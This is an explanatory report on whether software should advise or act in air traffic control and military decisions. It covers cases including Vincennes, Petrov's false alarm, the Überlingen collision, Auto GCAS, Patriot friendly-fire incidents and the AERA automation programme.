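The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar, but the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

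Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. He compared the ship's recordings with what the crew had reported as the aircraft approached.

| | Recorded by the ship | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder | Civil code | Military code associated with F-14s |

Captain Will Rogers fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. His crew had called it repeatedly by radio and got no reply. Fogarty thought that stress might have played a major part, along with the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The equipment made such distortion easier because it gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the previous reading in the middle of a battle.

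Whether software would have fired on the airliner depends on the rule its designers had chosen. A rule that treated a climbing aircraft with a civil code as harmless would have spared it, but a rule to fire at any aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have destroyed it, perhaps sooner. Displaying the word "climbing" beside the altitude would have been a simpler improvement. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had already judged the aircraft to be no threat, so a person could reach the right answer in the time available.

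### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new system. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

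According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board declassified in 2015, the Soviet Union's new satellites could detect land-based American missiles about 30 minutes before they arrived, while its main warning radars gave about 13 minutes' warning. Waiting for the radars to confirm an attack would therefore have used up about 17 minutes. The board estimated that Soviet leaders might have no more than ten minutes to choose a response.

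Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a nuclear attack, and in an emergency perhaps only the General Secretary. Petrov judged the warning false, so it didn't reach them with his endorsement, but they might have rejected it even if it had. The story relies heavily on what he told interviewers years later.

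A system that launched missiles on a satellite warning alone could have started a nuclear war that night. But a system that required radar confirmation, or ignored attacks of only five missiles, would have rejected the warning, as Petrov did. American officers had used similar checks during NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980. Unlike software, Petrov could apply such a check even if nobody had programmed it.

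### The KGB's computer model

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s also received computer advice over a much longer period. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had a model called VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It began operating in 1979 and compared the overall strength of the two superpowers. Of the systems in these cases, it was the closest to a military simulator.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, received a report every month.

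The score measured relative strength, so it could fall without any American preparation for war. If Soviet power stays the same while American power grows by a third, a score of 60 drops to 45, because 60 ÷ 1.33 is about 45. If American power then grows by another 12.5 percent, the score drops to 40. The KGB's analysts assumed that decisive superiority could tempt the United States to attack, so they would read this drop as a sign of danger even if the growth came partly from a stronger economy.

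The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because most of them had trained as engineers. It found no link between the model and military plans, and couldn't tell how much the score had influenced the Politburo. One passage mentions a Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words that would show who had claimed this.

The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing to attack. Some of them thought the instructions were badly designed because of rushed deadlines. American agencies may have made matters worse. The FBI noted that double agents had sometimes passed on material that could be read as evidence of plans for a first strike.

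### Able Archer, November 1983

NATO's Able Archer exercise of 7 to 11 November 1983 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union raised the alert level of its air forces in East Germany and Poland, and its intelligence officers looked for signs of a real attack.

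NATO's officers saw some of this activity and did not respond. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this was the right decision, but one made "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told the officers what the Soviet alert might mean. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders didn't see a genuine danger of imminent war. The board disagreed six years later. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, it wrote that it had "little doubt" the exercise had worried the Soviets. Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war.

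Letting VRYAN order an attack would have been reckless, since nobody could test whether 40 was the right threshold. But the model could still do harm as an adviser, because each monthly report could make leaders more fearful and more willing to raise their forces' readiness, which the other side might take as a threat. Soviet leaders could not check a score built from 40,000 judgements the way a controller can often check a warning on the radar screen.

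### AI-assisted target lists

The systems that help compile lists of targets in Gaza and Iran are targeting tools, not war-game simulators. They process intelligence about real people and buildings. They are relevant here because a person is supposed to review their recommendations before an attack.

Israel's military said in November 2023 that it uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help produce targets quickly, and that people review the system's recommendations.

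The more serious claims concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024, the Israeli news organisations +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. They said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person, mainly to check that the target was male.

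The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one officer. In both accounts a person approved the targets, but they differ on how much that person checked. The public evidence doesn't include the system's records or the reviewers' decisions, so it can't show which account is right.

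Even less is known about the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. Central Command claims to have struck more than 1,000 targets in a day with help from AI, but that doesn't establish which targets the software proposed or how many of its proposals people rejected. The Pentagon replies that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

If reviewers really spent 20 seconds on each person, letting the software act would have saved very little time and removed the last chance to catch a mistake. Giving reviewers more time and evidence from outside the system would be a better safeguard.

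### What accident records can show

ICAO's 2025 safety report lists 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023. These accidents include turbulence injuries and runway damage to aircraft, so the rate doesn't measure the safety of air traffic control software. A low rate is also weak evidence that advisory-only design is safe, because better engines, crew training and weather forecasts help keep it down.

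A clean record at one airport is even weaker evidence of safety. Reagan National's main runway handled an average of 819 scheduled flights a day in March 2023, or about 3 million over ten years at that rate. By the same arithmetic that applies to software tests, ten years without a collision would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the collision rate was below about one in a million flights, so the helicopter route could have been dangerous throughout that time.

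Near misses are more common, but the number depends on who is counting and how. The NTSB found several very different figures for the area around Reagan National, given here as yearly averages:

| What was counted | Period | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 2020–2024 | About 18 |
| Helicopters on two river routes within 500 feet of an airplane using the airport | 2018–2025 | About 67 |
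| Collision avoidance commands within 10 nautical miles, for any traffic | 2023–2025 | About 180 |
| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | About 4,700 |

Many of the encounters in the last row may have been legal, because pilots using visual separation have no fixed minimum distance. But the pilots' reports clearly missed many encounters. The FAA had access to the radar data behind some of the larger figures but had not used it to track these encounters before the accident.

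A near miss may have little to do with software. On 4 August 2026, the crew of the presidential helicopter tried at least twice to tell the tower at Reagan National that they were about to take off. The calls didn't get through, so the controller cleared an airliner to depart, and the two aircraft came too close, Airways reports.

Successes usually leave less evidence than failures. On 1 May 2025, a controller at Reagan National Airport told an airliner to abandon its landing after an Army helicopter climbed unexpectedly. Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* covers the incident because the aircraft came within 0.4 miles of each other, and it probably wouldn't have made the news if the controller had acted a minute earlier.

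Even less data is available for defence. NORAD's count of its missile display conferences is a rare public record of how often officers handled suspicious data without a crisis. Armed forces seldom publish how many recommendations their software makes, how many of these people reject, or how many of those rejections were right. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how often people catch bad advice.

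Advisory systems also need to be compared with systems that have more authority, which have had disasters too. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, and Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Comparing death tolls wouldn't show which design is safer, because the systems do different jobs and nobody knows how many accidents each has prevented.

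## Systems that must be obeyed or that act by themselves

Airline pilots must obey their collision avoidance system, and some air-defence weapons can fire by themselves. Software on the F-16 fighter can take the controls to keep the plane from hitting the ground. These systems deal with dangers that people have very little time to respond to and sometimes can't respond to at all.

### How TCAS chooses a command

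The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an airliner that works independently of air traffic control. ICAO's name for this type of system is ACAS. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. Every second, it recalculates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point:

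time left ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 450 knots, close at 900 knots. If they are 6 nautical miles apart, they have 24 seconds before they collide.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". These thresholds appear in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigators, on a collision over Überlingen.

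Measuring time instead of distance gives crews about the same warning at any speed. The resolution advisory comes at 8.75 miles if the aircraft are closing at 900 knots, but at 2.9 miles if they are closing at 300. The formula works badly for aircraft that converge slowly. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 60 knots have a minute left by this formula, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also adjusts the distance it uses, according to the FAA, and it gives no command if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

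TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by comparing the vertical distance each would put between the aircraft. The FAA gives the target as 300 to 700 feet. If only one direction achieves the target, TCAS picks that one. If both do, it picks the one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate through their transponders so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

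Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and 35 seconds from meeting. A crew that responds takes five seconds to react, the longest that ICAO's training guidance allowed in 2002, and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute for the other 30 seconds. Ignoring the time needed to build up speed, that moves the aircraft 750 feet. The aircraft pass 1,500 feet apart if both crews obey, and 750 feet apart if one crew does nothing. If one crew does the opposite of its command, both aircraft climb or both descend 750 feet, and they are still at the same altitude.

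On many airliners the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, has no connection to the controls, so it can only tell the pilots what to do. But the word "advisory" is misleading, because the rules leave the crew almost no choice. The main exception is when following the command would endanger the aircraft. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, argues that pilots should keep the final decision in principle but have no better basis for it than TCAS can give them. They also have no time to ask a controller.

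### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on paths that crossed at about a right angle. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M going from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft going from Bergamo to Brussels. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

A second controller was on the night shift but had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years when traffic was light. The remaining controller was working at two screens with different scales and radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus was approaching the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen. Technicians had put the radar system into a backup mode, which removed the visual conflict alert from his screens, and nobody had told him. They had also switched off the main telephone lines. The backup line was faulty, so he couldn't call Friedrichshafen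 about the Airbus, and trying to solve this took up much of his attention in the last five minutes.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert warns controllers in Karlsruhe, who try eleven times to phone Zurich and can't get through |
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
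| 36 | The Tupolev's crew start down. At the same moment, TCAS commands them to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain begins to descend |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out the climb command. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody there hears it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
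| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died, 69 of them in the Tupolev.

The instructions from TCAS and the controller together sent both aircraft down, but either source alone could have prevented the collision. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

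The controller could not see the TCAS commands. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew were calling him. The Boeing's two pilots had transmitted at the same time, which garbled the first part of their report, and a call from the Airbus covered the rest. The controller had also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

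The Tupolev's crew broke no clear rule. Their aircraft's manual described a controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their judgement. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but in a volume of mostly technical specifications. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the controller's late reaction, the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command, and the staffing in Zurich. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

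TCAS could also reverse its commands, which here would have meant telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. But the version on board allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending together. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that would have reversed the commands in time to prevent the collision, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed. A later version, TCAS 7.1, improved the reversal rules for such cases, according to an FAA booklet.

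### The rule change

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even if a controller had told them to do something else. A month later, EUROCONTROL told crews in its *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) to follow the command and notify the controller as soon as possible. ICAO later gave TCAS priority over controllers, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident.

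Under ICAO's procedures in 2002, controllers were already not supposed to try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. At Überlingen the controller didn't hear the pilot's report, so the BFU also recommended sending resolution advisories to controllers automatically.

### Do pilots obey?

Drozdowski and Michalski of EUROCONTROL used radar recordings from nine million flight hours over Europe to measure how often pilots follow TCAS resolution advisories. Their *What's Going On Up There* reports that pilots followed only 38 percent of them. In 58 percent of cases, pilots did the opposite or didn't follow the command. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal with the pilots' federation, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 percent, which leaves about 24 percent for the other failures.

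The figures were markedly better 12 seconds after the command, though pilots still flew almost a third of the manoeuvres incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, assessed responses at 8 and 12 seconds, so the 38 percent figure is probably for 8 seconds. That is a demanding test, because a crew climbing at 2,000 feet a minute who get a command to level off may take five seconds to react and another four to stop the climb smoothly. They would still be climbing after eight seconds, even though they were complying.

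The researchers also tried two ways of scoring pilots' responses and got different results. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* says that data recorded on board may be needed to establish which method is better, but that compliance is clearly low. It reports that an average of 122 flights a day crossed the same airspace with TCAS out of service.

Low compliance hasn't led to frequent collisions. EUROCONTROL told FlightGlobal that the study was "not well placed" to determine whether incorrect responses made flying less safe, though some left the aircraft much closer together vertically. TCAS leaves a margin, and many of the aircraft that trigger a command would probably have missed each other anyway. The Überlingen problem remains, because TCAS coordinates the directions in which the two aircraft should move and relies on both crews to follow its commands.

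One way to prevent slow and wrong-way responses is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus has developed a mode that does this while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it and fly by hand. But this turns TCAS from a system that pilots must obey into one that acts unless they stop it.

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer calculates in advance which command best balances preventing a collision with avoiding unnecessary alerts, and stores the answers in a table for the aircraft to look up. Pilots must still obey the commands. The newer equipment in the NTSB's simulations of the Washington collision belongs to the ACAS X family.

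### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot can fly a working fighter into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory worked with Lockheed Martin on software that takes over the controls to prevent these crashes.

The Auto GCAS software uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check whether the aircraft's projected path will hit the ground. If it will, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. AFRL says the recovery starts "at the last instant". The software returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude, according to Asia Times.

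A simplified example shows how late that instant can be. A fighter is 3,000 feet above flat ground, diving at 30 degrees at 820 feet a second, or about 490 knots. It is losing 410 feet of altitude a second and will crash in 7.3 seconds. The recovery has two parts:

- Rolling upright takes about one second and costs 410 feet.
- Pulling up at a net four times the force of gravity bends the path into a circle of radius speed² ÷ acceleration, which is 820² ÷ 129, or about 5,200 feet. Levelling off from 30 degrees then costs 5,200 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 700 feet.

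The aircraft therefore needs about 1,100 feet to recover. With no safety margin, the software could wait 4.6 seconds and begin the recovery 2.7 seconds before impact. A real system needs some margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's position.

Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. If the software pulled up whenever the ground was ten seconds away, it would keep interrupting attacks and low-level flights, and pilots would probably want to turn it off. Waiting gives a conscious pilot as much time as possible to recover first. DefenceTalk reports that the test team likewise described the software as acting only when impact is imminent.

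According to Defence Blog, Auto GCAS runs in the background and requires nothing from the pilot, who can override it. It is a veto system, though in the example above an alert pilot would have less than three seconds to use the veto. Advice would be useless to many of the pilots Auto GCAS protects. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness on separate flights in 2020. In both cases the software recovered the aircraft.

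In its latest, undated count, AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to Air Combat Command, it had saved four pilots as of 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software. AFRL estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this kind. The F-35 received it in 2019.

In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the arithmetic used earlier for software testing, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 560 recoveries. That failure rate would be terrible for a system that steered an aircraft all day, but Auto GCAS takes over only when a crash seems seconds away, and a recovery that works 559 times out of 560 is then far better than none. Unnecessary recoveries matter more than failed ones, and a count of lives saved doesn't include them.

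### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Aegis is the combat system on many US Navy ships, including the *Vincennes*. Both have semi-automatic modes, in which a person must approve each shot. They also have automatic modes, in which they fire at targets that match criteria the crew has set unless someone vetoes the shot.

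Automatic firing makes sense in a heavy missile attack. If a dozen missiles arrive within a minute, a crew that spends ten seconds approving each shot will have time to approve shots at only six.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, up to 62 American and allied Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

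But Patriots also shot down an American fighter and a British one, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board says one was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

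The Defense Science Board gave several reasons. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Patriot units also shared little data with other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board's task force thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in these 30 days friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

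As with conflict alerts, even a tiny error rate matters at that ratio. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But in the Defense Science Board's account, Patriots fired at 11 targets and two were friendly, so an operator who trusted the software completely would have been right about nine of the 11.

The task force recommended fixing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving data sharing and giving operators more control over major actions. As SpaceNews summarised it, the task force thought Patriot had too much autonomy. But the task force didn't state in its public summary whether software or a person took the final step in each shooting, so that document can't show that a semi-automatic mode would have saved the aircraft. Operators are likely to approve a shot if they see a fighter labelled as a missile,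 have been taught to trust the label and have no other information.

### When people accept direct action

The table compares the three kinds of system. The entries are an interpretation, and the air-defence column assumes an automatic mode.

| | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Patriot and Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 35 seconds in cruising flight | A few seconds | Seconds to a few minutes |
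| Goal | Keep two aircraft apart | Miss the ground | Destroy enemy missiles without hitting friendly aircraft |
| Possible actions | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | Roll upright and pull up | Fire or hold fire, for each target |
| Cost of a false activation | Usually a short detour | Usually an interrupted manoeuvre | Possibly the death of a friendly crew |
| Ease of reversal | The crew returns to the cleared altitude | The pilot takes back control | None once a missile hits |

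Judging by TCAS and Auto GCAS, aviation authorities and air forces are most willing to give up the advisory rule when a person has too little time to decide or may be unconscious, when sensors can measure the danger directly, and when one of a few simple manoeuvres will deal with it. An unnecessary manoeuvre by either system also usually does little harm and is easy to undo. Both systems intervene only after other protections have failed, so people still do the ordinary work.

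A controller's clearance rarely meets these conditions, because controllers often have several minutes and many possible solutions.

At Überlingen, TCAS issued commands that would have prevented the collision, but not everyone involved had learned that those commands took priority. When a system shares authority over an aircraft with someone else, there must be a rule for whose command to follow when they conflict, and everyone has to know it, however good the software is. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because the only other authority is the pilot in the same cockpit, who can override it.

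Patriot meets the conditions on time and simple actions, but not those on how harmful and reversible mistakes are. It also has to identify its target. TCAS and Auto GCAS don't, because TCAS has to avoid all aircraft, friendly or hostile, and Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground. Patriot's radar can measure an object's speed and direction quite well, but its software must infer from them whether the object is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft.

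Armed forces accepted automatic firing anyway, because a missile that gets through can kill far more people than a mistaken shot. That trade is not unreasonable. If slower, more careful checking in 2003 had saved the three crew members but let one missile hit a crowded barracks, more people might have died. But with nine missiles in a month, operators would often have had time to check without letting any through. The case for automatic firing is much stronger on a night with dozens of missiles in the air than on a day with hundreds of friendly flights and no missiles.

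Commanders could try to limit automatic fire to ballistic missiles, which follow paths that no aircraft normally flies, and require approval for everything else. That would be safer than firing automatically at all targets, but it would still depend on the software to distinguish ballistic missiles from aircraft, and in 2003 the software classified one of the two fighters as a ballistic missile.

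## Why advisory systems are pushed towards acting

Controllers and commanders usually have more time to decide than a pilot who has just received a collision avoidance instruction to climb. But growing traffic, staff shortages and faster opponents give their organisations reasons to let software carry out its own advice.

### More flights for each controller

European air traffic may grow by 50 percent by 2040, according to sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026). In 1997, the National Research Council ruled out hiring more controllers and giving each one a smaller piece of airspace as a solution to traffic growth.

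Suppose a controller spends 100 seconds on each flight, 60 watching the aircraft and planning its path and 40 on radio calls, such as greeting the crew and passing them to the next controller. If two controllers split the airspace, each watches the flight for half as long, but both must make the calls.

| Controllers sharing the airspace | Seconds each spends on a flight | Most flights they can handle in an hour |
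|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36 |
| 2 | 70 | 51 |
| 4 | 55 | 65 |
| 8 | 47.5 | 76 |

Eight controllers handle only about twice as many flights as one. The total stays below 90 flights an hour, or one every 40 seconds, however finely managers divide the airspace.

Even if advisory software did all the watching and planning for a single controller, the calls would still take 40 seconds a flight, which limits the controller to 90 flights an hour. The real limit would be lower, because the controller would also need time to look at the traffic and check the advice. To handle more than 90, the centre has to shorten the calls, for example with data link, or let software make them.

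Some centres can't find enough controllers for today's traffic. Nöhren and colleagues give this shortage as a reason for developing AutoTraMICS, and expect that replacing controllers who retire may become harder.

Long delays don't prove that a centre has reached its ceiling, though. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, more than halved its summer delays in 2026 while traffic stayed broadly the same. It handled 842,259 flights from May to September, about 5,500 a day (Orban, 2026, *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*).

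### Faster decisions in war

In the third DASH experiment, AI tools cut the time needed to produce courses of action from about 19 minutes to less than one. If a commander then takes ten minutes to study the options and approve one, the whole process shrinks from about 29 minutes to less than 11. Even instant software would save less than another minute, so anyone who wants a faster decision will look next at the commander's review.

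A headquarters can shorten those ten minutes by showing fewer options or explaining them better. It can also approve a class of actions in advance, as Patriot crews do in automatic mode. The time saved matters a great deal when enemy missiles are in the air, but hardly at all when a staff is planning next week's river crossing.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy adds to the pressure on advisory systems to act. One project, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation and create feedback loops between simulation and operations.

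A feedback loop can send results from real missions back to a simulation without sending orders to real units. Those results could correct the simulation's assumptions, which would help with the lack of evidence that Davis and Blumenthal complained about in 1991. The loop becomes dangerous if a tactic that worked in the simulator reaches real units before anyone has judged whether it suits the real situation.

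NATO's principles for military AI call for clear human responsibility and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. They don't require a person to approve each action, so a system that acts unless a person vetoes it could comply.

### AERA

The most ambitious American attempt to let software issue clearances began more than 40 years ago. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981), an FAA document, describes a system called Automated En Route Air Traffic Control that would predict conflicts 10 to 30 minutes ahead, work out solutions, send the clearances by data link or synthetic voice, and accept the pilots' acknowledgements. Controllers would manage the system, step in when they wanted to, and handle situations too complicated for it.

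Saving fuel was a large part of the appeal. Air traffic procedures had kept flights from New York to Washington at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of the ideal 24,000 to 26,000, so they burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis estimated that saving 3 percent of fuel could raise an airline's profits by 30 percent.

They wrote that such restrictions existed because controllers couldn't coordinate every flight individually, not because the airspace was full. On one restricted route in the Northeast, removing the limit would have produced a potential conflict only 1 percent of the time. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis thought that software that predicted conflicts and suggested solutions, without issuing clearances, might be enough for controllers to manage the route safely. They also proposed a partial AERA that would do most of the same calculations but leave the controller to issue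 each clearance.

The document also considered what would happen if a centre's computers failed. AERA would keep sending backup clearances to neighbouring facilities for storage, and traffic would thin out until controllers could handle it with whatever equipment still worked.

Domogala writes in *Back To The Future*, an article for the controllers' federation, that the project began after the 1981 strike, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. Domogala says it promised to replace "those pesky and disruptive controllers". The strike may have made automation more attractive, but the idea came earlier. The FAA's document is dated 24 March 1981, more than four months before the strike, and refers to a programme already under way.

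### Why AERA never controlled traffic

The MITRE Corporation developed AERA in stages. The FAA's 1985 plan scheduled the first to enter service in 1993 and the last, AERA 3, by 2000, according to *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an engineer on the project. Nelson and his colleagues tried to convince controllers that supervising the software would be better than the stressful work of directing each aircraft. Klein's *The Human Air Traffic Management Role* offers hypotheses about what a supervisor would do all day, which was still a research question, and outlines the studies needed to test them.

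AERA depended on a new generation of computers and controller workstations called the Advanced Automation System. In 1983 the FAA expected the system to cost $2.5 billion. By 1994 the estimate had reached $7.6 billion, with completion as late as 2003. The FAA then cancelled parts of the system and scaled back others. Congressional auditors reported in *Evolution and Status of FAA's Automation Program* (Dillingham, 1998) that the FAA had spent about $2.6 billion, of which $1.5 billion was wasted.

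One expensive requirement was that the system could malfunction for no more than three seconds a year. The equipment then in use was allowed two hours, and the FAA later relaxed the three-second limit to five minutes. A strict limit would have made sense for AERA 3, because controllers who no longer planned the traffic themselves would have struggled to take over without warning.

Nelson's team calculated that airlines and other airspace users would gain more from AERA than the whole programme cost, mainly through better routes. But the FAA, which had to pay for it, would save nothing. More screens and processors would increase maintenance costs, and merging facilities would move controllers into busier centres, where salaries were higher.

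Nelson blames Congress for cancelling the programme, while Dillingham describes a restructuring by the FAA. Nelson also says the people involved never agreed on what went wrong. AERA 3 never reached a safety trial with real aircraft.

Parts of the research survived in tools that advise controllers. The only AERA function that Nelson knew to be in service by 2011 was a version of the conflict probe. MITRE also developed PARR, an addition to URET that helps controllers find solutions to conflicts. Kirk, Bowen and colleagues trace PARR to laboratory work for AERA in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

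### The Advanced Airspace Concept

Heinz Erzberger at NASA developed a later design for automatic control, the Advanced Airspace Concept. Software on the ground would find a new path for each aircraft in a conflict and send it to the cockpit by data link. Erzberger's *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* describes the algorithm that would choose these paths.

The concept has several layers of protection. A second program looks for conflicts less than about three minutes away and calculates a quick turn. Controllers take over any aircraft that loses its data link or has a fault on board, and TCAS remains the last defence. In one simulation, researchers used the second program only as an adviser. It displayed headings beside the aircraft's symbol, and nothing happened unless the controller acted on them.

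The complete concept hasn't controlled live traffic. In *A Near-Term Concept for Trajectory-Based Operations with Air/Ground Data Link Communication* (2010), McNally, Mueller and colleagues called simulations of related automation promising but said it needed testing in real operations. Twelve years later, in *Trajectory Specification Applied to Terminal Airspace* (2022), Paielli, also at NASA, wrote that people still did the controlling "despite major efforts" to automate it. Paielli thinks the job is very hard to automate safely but that airspace can't handle much denser traffic until somebody does.

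### Current European projects

The European ATM Master Plan, which guides the modernisation of air traffic management in Europe, sets out six levels of automation. At level 0, software only shows information. At level 2, which has the slightly misleading name "task execution support", it also proposes solutions, but the controller still gives every command. At level 4, high automation, software carries out most tasks itself, and level 5 is full automation.

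The Maastricht air traffic control centre's existing tools detect conflicts between aircraft. Its ARGOS project would first add advice by showing controllers conflict-free solutions, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*. The centre's director, Santurbano, describes the project as still under development and says in *Keynote Presentation by J Santurbano* that the system could later perform some tasks by sending instructions to aircraft over data link.

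In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx describes a worrying stage on the way to full automation, in which software makes most of the decisions and operators monitor it, but its developers haven't paid enough attention to what the operators need. This fits the finding by Onnasch and colleagues that people cope worse with failures as automation takes over more of the decision-making.

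In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute leads Project Bluebird with help from NATS. The researchers are using machine learning to build AI agents that direct aircraft in a digital twin, a computer copy of real airspace. This lets them see, without risk to passengers, what happens when the software acts.

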